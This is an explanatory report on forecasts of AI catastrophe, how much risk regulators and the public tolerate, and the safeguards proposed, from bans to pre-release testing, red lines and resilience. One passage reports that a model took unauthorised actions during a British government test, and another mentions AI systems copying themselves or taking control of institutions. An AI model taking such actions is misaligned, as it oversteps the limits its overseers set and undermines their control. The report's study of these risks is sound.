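Assuming that such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds that it would come by 2035. Given the experts' 62%, the overall chance is roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon, which gets far more attention than infrastructure errors in American laws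 and company policies.

For the much larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts' answers were:

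| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

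The experts' overall estimate would also depend on how likely they think each scenario is, so none of these figures is that estimate. Someone who thought the two scenarios were equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 3%.

The institute also asked about catastrophes on this scale from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%.

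Some of the panel's forecasts covered harms that aren't measured in deaths. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. In the same scenario, the panel expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. A few years of losses at that rate would total well over $100 billion, but they would come from many separate crimes rather than one event.

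Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is about three times the 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031, so they seem to expect a government to find the risk unacceptable before a large disaster forces it to act. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

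### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Between June and October 2022, the institute that ran the 2026 panel held a tournament that rewarded 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, interviewed the institute's research director about the results. Specialists gave a 20% chance that a tenth of humanity would die within a short period by 2100, from any cause, and superforecasters gave 9%. For human extinction, specialists gave 6% and superforecasters 1%.

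For AI alone, the superforecasters' medians were about 2% for a catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction. AI specialists gave 12% and 3%.

Karger warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the figures could be too high or too low. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but they get no such feedback when judging whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.1%.

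The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists had given a 21.4% chance, and superforecasters 9.3%, to the result AI went on to achieve on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. The 2026 panel links faster progress to greater danger, so the tournament's risk figures may also be too low, though forecasters who misjudged test scores could still be right about extinction.

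More discussion doesn't seem to bring forecasters closer to agreement. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed about AI, and they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that afterwards the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, nearly 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

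Much of their disagreement was about timing. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that both groups put the chance of very powerful AI existing by 2100 at about 90%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The two groups would therefore disagree sharply over whether AI met a limit on annual risk, but hardly at all over a limit on total risk across 1,000 years.

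### How much risk Australians would accept

A forecast of 5% tells a government nothing about whether its citizens would accept 5%. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a University of Queensland survey that asked 933 Australians about this more directly:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
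- Half wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

These answers show low tolerance for risk, but they don't all imply the same limit. If half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe and everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% risk. Suppose a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people. A 1% chance of that is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths. At the 150 deaths a year that Noetel gives for aviation, it would take more than 50,000 years for flying to cause that many deaths.

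People can consistently hold both views. The aviation standard describes what they expect of a product, while the 1% question included an enormous benefit in exchange for the risk. Many people who want safe medicines would take a dangerous drug if it were the only cure for a fatal disease. But a legislator who quoted only the 94% would conclude that the public will accept almost no risk, while one who quoted only the half who didn't refuse might set a limit thousands of times looser.

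Support for a 50-year delay is also hard to interpret. It may reflect how strongly people feel, or they may not have been thinking about what they would go without. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the possible gains from rapid progress include ten more years of life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that can't currently be eradicated. A 70-year-old with one of those diseases would lose a great deal by waiting until 2076.

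Even so, half the Australians surveyed rejected a 1% risk in exchange for 20 extra years and a solution to climate change. Those terms are better than the ones forecasters expect. The expert panel's rapid scenario comes with about ten extra years and a 10% risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel compares the public's standard with the forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation, or 30,000 times on AI experts' estimates. He estimates the risk of flying at one death per 30 million flights, or about 150 deaths a year. He compares living with AI to boarding a plane when five Dreamliners crash every day.

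His article doesn't show the calculation, but it gives a range of 2% to 12% for catastrophic risk by 2100 and credits forecasters from prediction tournaments. Those are the two groups' figures for AI in the 2022 tournament. The 4,000 can be rebuilt from them, though this is an inference about his method:

1. Superforecasters gave extinction a 0.4% chance. Multiplied by 8 billion people, that is 32 million expected deaths.
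2. They gave a catastrophe a 2% chance, which includes the 0.4%. The remaining 1.6%, multiplied by 800 million deaths, adds 12.8 million.
3. The total is 44.8 million. Spread over the 75 years to 2100, it comes to about 600,000 deaths a year.
4. Dividing 600,000 by 150 aviation deaths gives 4,000.

Repeating the calculation with the AI specialists' 12% and 3% gives about 28,000, close to Noetel's 30,000. The Dreamliner comparison is also consistent, since 600,000 deaths a year at five crashes a day works out to about 330 people per plane, roughly the capacity of the largest Dreamliner.

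Step 4 depends heavily on which year of flying one chooses. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 420 deaths in airline accidents in 2025, nearly three times Noetel's figure. In 1985, the worst year on record, there were 2,230. Other assumptions matter as much:

| Assumptions | Expected AI deaths a year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022, 150 aviation deaths | 600,000 | 4,000 |
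| The same, with 420 aviation deaths | 600,000 | 1,400 |
| The same as the first row, but every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| AI specialists in 2022 | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
| Expert panel in 2026, rapid progress, every catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of humanity | 1.1 million | 7,100 |
| The sceptics' 0.12%, if it means that everyone dies | 128,000 | 850 |

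All rows except the second use 150 aviation deaths. The expected deaths would more than triple if the calculation used the mean estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers instead of the median. Kestin and Soares note that the median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

A different calculation could change the figure of 4,000 a lot, but AI would still fail the aviation standard. For AI to cause no more expected deaths than aviation's 150 a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be at most about 1 in 700,000, even if no lesser disaster were possible. The sceptics' estimate is 850 times that. Anyone who rejects Noetel's conclusion therefore has to reject the forecasts altogether, because adjusting the arithmetic isn't enough.

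His image of crashing planes also misleads in other ways. The 600,000 deaths are worldwide, and Australia's share would be about 2,000 a year. They are also an average over possible futures, most of which contain no such catastrophe. Five Dreamliners crashing every day would be a steady loss that everyone could see, and governments would ground the planes within hours, but people may see no sign of an AI catastrophe until it is too late to respond.

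Dividing total deaths by total deaths also ignores how much people fly, so it is fairer to compare the risks to one person. On the superforecasters' figures, the average person has about a 1 in 13,400 chance per year of dying in an AI catastrophe. At one death per 30 million flights, someone would have to take six flights a day to face the same risk. Fortune (2025) reports a higher risk for 2018 to 2022, one death per 13.7 million boardings, which would reduce that to about three flights a day.

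Aviation was once a less demanding standard. Between 1968 and 1977, according to Fortune, there was one death per 350,000 boardings, nearly 40 times the recent rate.

### Limits that pair severity with probability

Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators in industries such as nuclear power set out how much risk is tolerable. They use a frequency-fatality diagram, with the number of deaths in an accident on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of such accidents on the vertical axis. The regulator draws a line that slopes downwards, because people will accept a deadlier accident only if it is rarer. Many regulators draw two lines. A risk above the upper line is unacceptable whatever the benefits, while a risk below the lower line needs no further reduction. Between the lines, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until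 the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

British regulators set the upper line at 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower line at 1 in a million a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances. Suppose an AI model adds a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The risk lies between the lines, so the developer has to consider further safeguards. A filter that halved the risk would save 0.01 lives a year on average. At $2 million a year, it would cost $200 million per life saved, and the developer could probably refuse to add it. If the same attack would kill a million people, the filter would save ten lives a year on average at $200,000 each, and refusing would be very hard to justify.

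A regulator also has to decide how steeply the lines fall. If an event that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely, the British upper line is at 1 in 10 million a year for a million deaths and 1 in 8 billion for 800 million. The expert panel's forecast for slow progress, 1% by 2050, is about 1 in 2,500 a year, more than three million times the limit for 800 million deaths. No regulator designed the line for anything so large, and a worldwide technology with worldwide benefits might deserve a looser limit than lorries carrying chemicals in Britain do. But even if the line were a thousand times looser, the forecast would be more than three thousand times too high.

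Regulators have no standard threshold for unacceptable risk. For an event that kills 1,000 people, Swiss regulators of fixed installations and tunnels consider a chance of 1 in a billion per year unacceptable, a limit 100,000 times stricter than the one British regulators set for dangerous cargo. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually choose a threshold by borrowing from another industry, looking at the risks people already take in activities such as driving, or weighing costs against benefits. Maritime regulators weighed costs against benefits by using airline revenues to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death, then applying that ratio to ships. This method would work less well for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than it earns for the company whose model made it.

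The scope of a limit matters as much as its level. US regulators once allowed a rocket launch to pose a risk of 30 in a million from debris, another 30 from toxic gas and another 30 from blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. An AI regulator who limited the risk from each model but not the total could allow far too much risk. If each new model may add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and companies release 100 models a year, the total is about 1% a year. Half the Australians in the Queensland survey refused a 1% risk even in return for 20 more years of life.

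A frequency-fatality line covers groups of people who die in a single event, so 1,000 separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot wouldn't appear on it. To cover separate deaths, other industries also limit each person's risk of death, often to 1 in a million a year. For a chatbot with 500 million users, that limit would permit 500 deaths a year. Regulators can tighten it for vulnerable people, as regulators of US oil and gas facilities do near schools and hospitals.

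Neither kind of limit covers harm to rights or institutions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, therefore defines intolerable risks more widely, to include severe harm to human rights, severe inequality and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". An earlier draft covered only capabilities that people could misuse, and slow, cumulative harms were added after consultation with other specialists.

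The Berkeley team recommends a procedure for setting red lines but leaves the final choice to governments and developers. Analysts would first identify each type of harm and assess its possible severity, then estimate how much an AI model adds to its likelihood compared with a suitable base case. They would decide which combinations of severity and likelihood are intolerable, include a margin for error, and use qualitative judgement where they cannot quantify the risk. For example, if society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance and estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, the developer should act when the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. The team wants thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and would rather set them too cautiously than wait for better data.

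A tenfold margin like that is easy to apply to deaths, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for an unwelcome change in values, or who decides that the change is unwelcome. The Berkeley team proposes setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, which could make the choice more legitimate but not measurable.

### Are the estimates good enough to regulate by?

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds and rarely set a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 8% on how well it defined its risk tolerance, and recommended that the company state the maximum risk it would accept, expressed as a probability and a severity.

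The main argument against setting risk limits is that the estimates are too poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk limits, say specialists don't understand well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them, so neither has all the relevant information. The Berkeley team adds that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may produce "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. Forecasts run from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, so a regulator could find one to support almost any decision.

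A limit on acceptable risk could make risk estimates less accurate. A company allowed to release a model only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000 has a strong reason to estimate 1 in 20,000, and the uncertainty is large enough that it could do so without obviously lying.

One reply is that a company that releases a model accepts whatever risk the model carries, and outsiders can't tell how much risk that is unless the company states a limit. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide that a profitable model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready. To deal with biased estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check them or require companies to use outside assessors.

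Better methods could also narrow the range. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose borrowing a technique from older industries. Analysts trace the paths from a system to the harm it could cause instead of guessing at the final probability. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a biological attack, where separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with each step: forming the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. This exposes each assumption and makes it harder for one assessor to steer the result. The result is still uncertain because errors multiply. If each of the five estimates is too low by a third, the final probability is too low by a factor of more than seven.

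A regulator needs a precise estimate of risk mainly when serious estimates fall on both sides of its limit. If a government held AI as a whole to anything like the aviation standard, even the sceptics' estimate would be hundreds of times too high, so the government could act without deciding who was right. If it would tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe this century, some estimates would be above the limit and others below it, so its policy would depend on which forecasters it believed.

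Decisions about a single model are harder still. An official can't use a forecast for all AI up to 2100 to work out whether releasing one more model adds a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe, and no panel has a record of answering such questions. This is the strongest reason to use risk limits mainly for setting capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. The Delphi panel's averages reached that level for 18 of its 24 risks. The article names no framework, but the British limits support its claim, since 10% over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the rate that British regulators call unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths.

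## What do the public and specialists propose to prevent it?

Most people want AI to develop more slowly and want someone other than the companies to check it. Many specialists agree, but they disagree about which event a safeguard has to stop, and therefore about how early it has to act. Their proposals follow four main strategies:

| Strategy | When it mainly acts | What triggers it | What it assumes about harm |
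|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Before anyone builds it | Any attempt to build it | One event could be irreversible |
| Conditional safeguards | Before release | A measured capability | Tests will reveal the danger in time |
| Red lines | During use | A forbidden use or behaviour | Some acts are intolerable whatever the death toll |
| Resilience | During and after harm | Nothing, because the defences are always in place | Society can absorb and correct most harm |

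None of the four waits for a number of deaths or dollars.

### Before anyone builds it

Pollsters most often ask about speed. In October 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure for February, 63%, but only 19% of Pew's respondents thought the pace was about right, and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC's three answers account for 99% of its respondents, so some people with no settled view may have chosen "about right".

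It's less clear whether Democrats and Republicans agree. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". President Trump has argued against a slowdown, which may have influenced his supporters, though differences between the two polls could also explain the wider gap in AP-NORC's results.

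People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want anything from keeping chatbots out of primary schools to closing every AI laboratory. Questions about a pause are more specific, but their wording affects the result. In spring 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful systems, YouGov found 58% to 61% of Americans in favour. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used more neutral wording, which said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. They found 51% in favour and 25% opposed, and warned that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" because the subject is so new.

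Few of these questions mention the downside of a slowdown. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that did. Eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 poll covered in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". But "careful" is easy to agree with, and a voter who chose it might support a six-week delay but oppose a ten-year one, or change sides if China took the lead.

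In an Australian poll from January 2026, support for strict AI rules varied with the choices offered. According to the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 36% wanted "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation", 53% wanted a balanced approach and 5% wanted minimal rules. The pollster then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned. Including those who leaned towards strict rules raised support to 69%, so nearly half of that majority had first chosen the balanced approach. The University of Queensland's question about a ten-year delay is unusual because it states both the length of the delay and the reduction in risk it would bring.

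### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement.

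A ban makes most sense if the first uncontrolled superintelligence could permanently end human control, because evidence that arrived afterwards would be useless. It therefore puts the burden of proof on the builders and doesn't require anyone to estimate how many people might die. The introduction to the statement also mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, but the ban would affect these only where superintelligence caused them, and companies could go on selling today's chatbots.

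Neither condition has a numerical threshold. If 80% of researchers judged a design controllable and the other 20% expected it to kill everyone, some people would call that broad consensus and others would be horrified. Public buy-in is just as hard to define. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults shortly before it published the statement. The institute reported that 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. In the same poll, people's knowledge of AI was described as "broad, but not deep". If 64% support is enough to justify a ban, the same level of opposition might one day be enough to lift it, even if people knew no more about AI than they do now.

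Support for a principle may not extend to a policy either. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but cautioned that those people might not support specific measures. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2024 poll and favours caution, told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". Voters could hold that view and still support the ban, because it would stop only one kind of AI.

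Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What a six-week delay achieves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from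 theft and to improve its alignment.

Unlike the delays earlier in the year, this one was not prompted by an incident. According to Nolan (2026), Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July. In one, a model took unauthorised actions during a British government test. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how long the new delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research, so its researchers can presumably use anything they learn in December in the January run.

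A shorter delay could achieve more if it applied to every new model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

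The two-to-three-day figure covers only part of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the world is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

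Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. According to Amodei, US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed because China was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

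### Before release

Conditional safeguards allow development to continue until tests show that a model can do something dangerous. AI companies' capability thresholds work this way, and Amodei wants legislation to add outside checks. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and outside evaluators would work within the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

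The public seems to support something similar. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate "the use of artificial intelligence" much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls which medicines and medical devices can be sold. 55% were in favour and 41% opposed. Three months later, Elsey and Moss estimated support at 70% from a very similar question. Both questions are only indirect evidence about mandatory testing. The FDA requires tests before a medicine goes on sale, but some respondents might have taken regulating the "use" of AI to mean rules for hospitals and employers.

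The 2024 poll in TIME mentioned "aggressive testing requirements", but as a way for the United States to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Half of voters agreed with this combined proposal. Voters who wanted the tests but thought the larger aim unrealistic had no answer that fit their view.

People agree much less about who should oversee AI. Voters in the Fox News poll divided almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found doubts about the government too, across age groups and education levels.

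Specialists who agree on little else support outside checks. Lifland backs mandatory testing and embedded evaluators even though he thinks Amodei's programme doesn't go far enough. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who oppose most emergency restrictions on AI companies, list auditing among the measures both sides accept.

But a test achieves little if nothing happens when a model fails it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the main laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that more tests or audits would have any power to constrain them. He adds that companies have given embedded evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so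 immature. He would still rather have the government make those decisions than trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

Two voluntary agreements now include outside checks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

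Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. Without such a limit, testers can report what a model does but not whether the signatories consider it too dangerous. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

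### During use

A red line forbids a specific use or behaviour, regardless of how likely the harm is or how many people it would affect. Since February 2025, for example, the EU has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and officials don't have to show that anyone has died or lost money. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its organisers list possible prohibitions on uses, such as mass surveillance, and on behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission.

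Red lines can cover the harms to rights and institutions that severity scales handle badly, but it is hard to decide exactly where to draw them. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. But companies have used AI for years to make their chips run more efficiently, which nobody wants to ban. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei asks for a principled way to draw a line between these extremes and offers the 60-to-90-day wait as one, which an inspector can check more easily than how much a researcher understood.

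A red line also needs someone with the power to enforce it. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it wouldn't use the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September.

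The public's red lines often concern uses of AI that affect people more directly. Only 34% of Americans would allow AI even to assist with hiring decisions, and 26% with parole decisions, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. And 76% say employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

About 8 in 10 US adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Specialists might take that as concern about systems that nobody can shut down, but a job applicant could give the same answer because they want a person to read their application. These two concerns require different laws.

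### After harm

Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their main example is the internet, which let malicious programs spread by themselves and do billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by improving their products and paying people to report flaws, and defenders used the same automated tools as attackers to find weaknesses first, but governments didn't restrict access to computers.

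An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that restricting access to dangerous AI is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. The essay estimates that models the public can use are at most a few months behind the best. A cheaper way to train models could make the restrictions useless, and a society that had relied on them would have no other defence.

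For biological weapons, they recommend defences at the later steps of an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. For example, an attacker might need materials, equipment and practical skill, and have a 1 in 2 chance of getting each, so the chance of getting all three is 1 in 8. If better defences cut the chances for materials and equipment to 1 in 4 each, the overall chance would fall to 1 in 32. Even if an AI model then supplied all the missing skill, the overall chance would be 1 in 16, half the original.

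In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every practical obstacle. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defence.

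Resilience works only if society can still adapt after a disaster. Companies could improve their software after the first computer worms because they still had programmers, electricity and a working economy. Nobody could do the same after human extinction, or after an AI system had taken control of the institutions meant to respond. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence and supporters of resilience therefore disagree mostly about how likely an unrecoverable first disaster is. If it is very unlikely, a ban gives up enormous benefits for little safety; otherwise, better patching and DNA screening help but aren't enough.

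Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a more practical weakness, which is that resilience needs legislators, several agencies, hospitals and power companies to spend money and work together. They call the US government's record on this underwhelming so far, and see it as one reason why restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive.

Liability also applies after harm, but the prospect of paying for it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that companies should pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI regulation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees.

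One reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion carelessly helped cause a pandemic that killed a million people, and courts valued each life at $10 million, it would owe $10 trillion. The company could pay in full for a single death, but it could pay at most a tenth of what it owed for the pandemic, so the threat of lawsuits would give it far too little reason to prevent the disaster.

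In the Australian poll, 38% of respondents said government should be most responsible for managing the risks of AI, and 27% said technology companies and AI providers, according to the Safe AI Campaign. This question is close to one about liability, but it doesn't measure support for liability, because someone who wants the government to manage the risks may still want companies to pay when things go wrong.

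### Whom each measure protects

Several of these measures would do a lot against a mass-casualty attack and nothing for one person in trouble, or the reverse:

| Measure | An engineered pandemic | A teenager whom a chatbot encourages towards suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Helps only if the attack needs a superintelligence | No effect |
| Testing before release | Helps if testers look for weapons knowledge | Helps if testers try long conversations about distress |
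| Screening of DNA orders | Helps | No effect |
| Age limits and parental controls | No effect | May help |
| Liability | Weak, because the company can't pay for all the harm | Can compensate the family and gives the company a reason to prevent more deaths |

Agreement on outside testing can hide this difference because the two kinds of harm need different tests. A biologist can check in an afternoon whether a model will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Finding out what the model tells a lonely 15-year-old after three months of nightly conversation takes much longer and requires a different expert. An auditor hired to look for catastrophic risks could approve a model without running the second test.

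The four strategies address job losses even less directly. In AP-NORC polling, Americans were about as likely to say that the government should protect workers as that it should keep AI under human control. Voters also lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A ban or a waiting period would postpone some job losses, but a model could pass every safety test and still replace a truck driver. Kapoor and colleagues plan to study disruption to the labour market, but supporting people who lose their jobs would also take measures such as unemployment insurance, retraining or a new tax. Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe leave these measures to other areas of policy.

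## Why do the public and specialists draw the line differently?

Most members of the public worry more about AI than most specialists do, yet they don't expect more disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public gave a 35% chance of an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. AI researchers know the technology best, but few of those in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. Several plausible explanations for this gap don't fit these two results.

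### Weighing risk against benefit

Specialists may mind the risks less. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024; journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, April 2026), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 scenarios, ranging from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall.

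The experts expected more of these developments to happen, saw less risk and more benefit in them, and felt better about them overall. Perceived risk counted half as much as perceived benefit in the public's overall judgment, and a third as much in the experts'.

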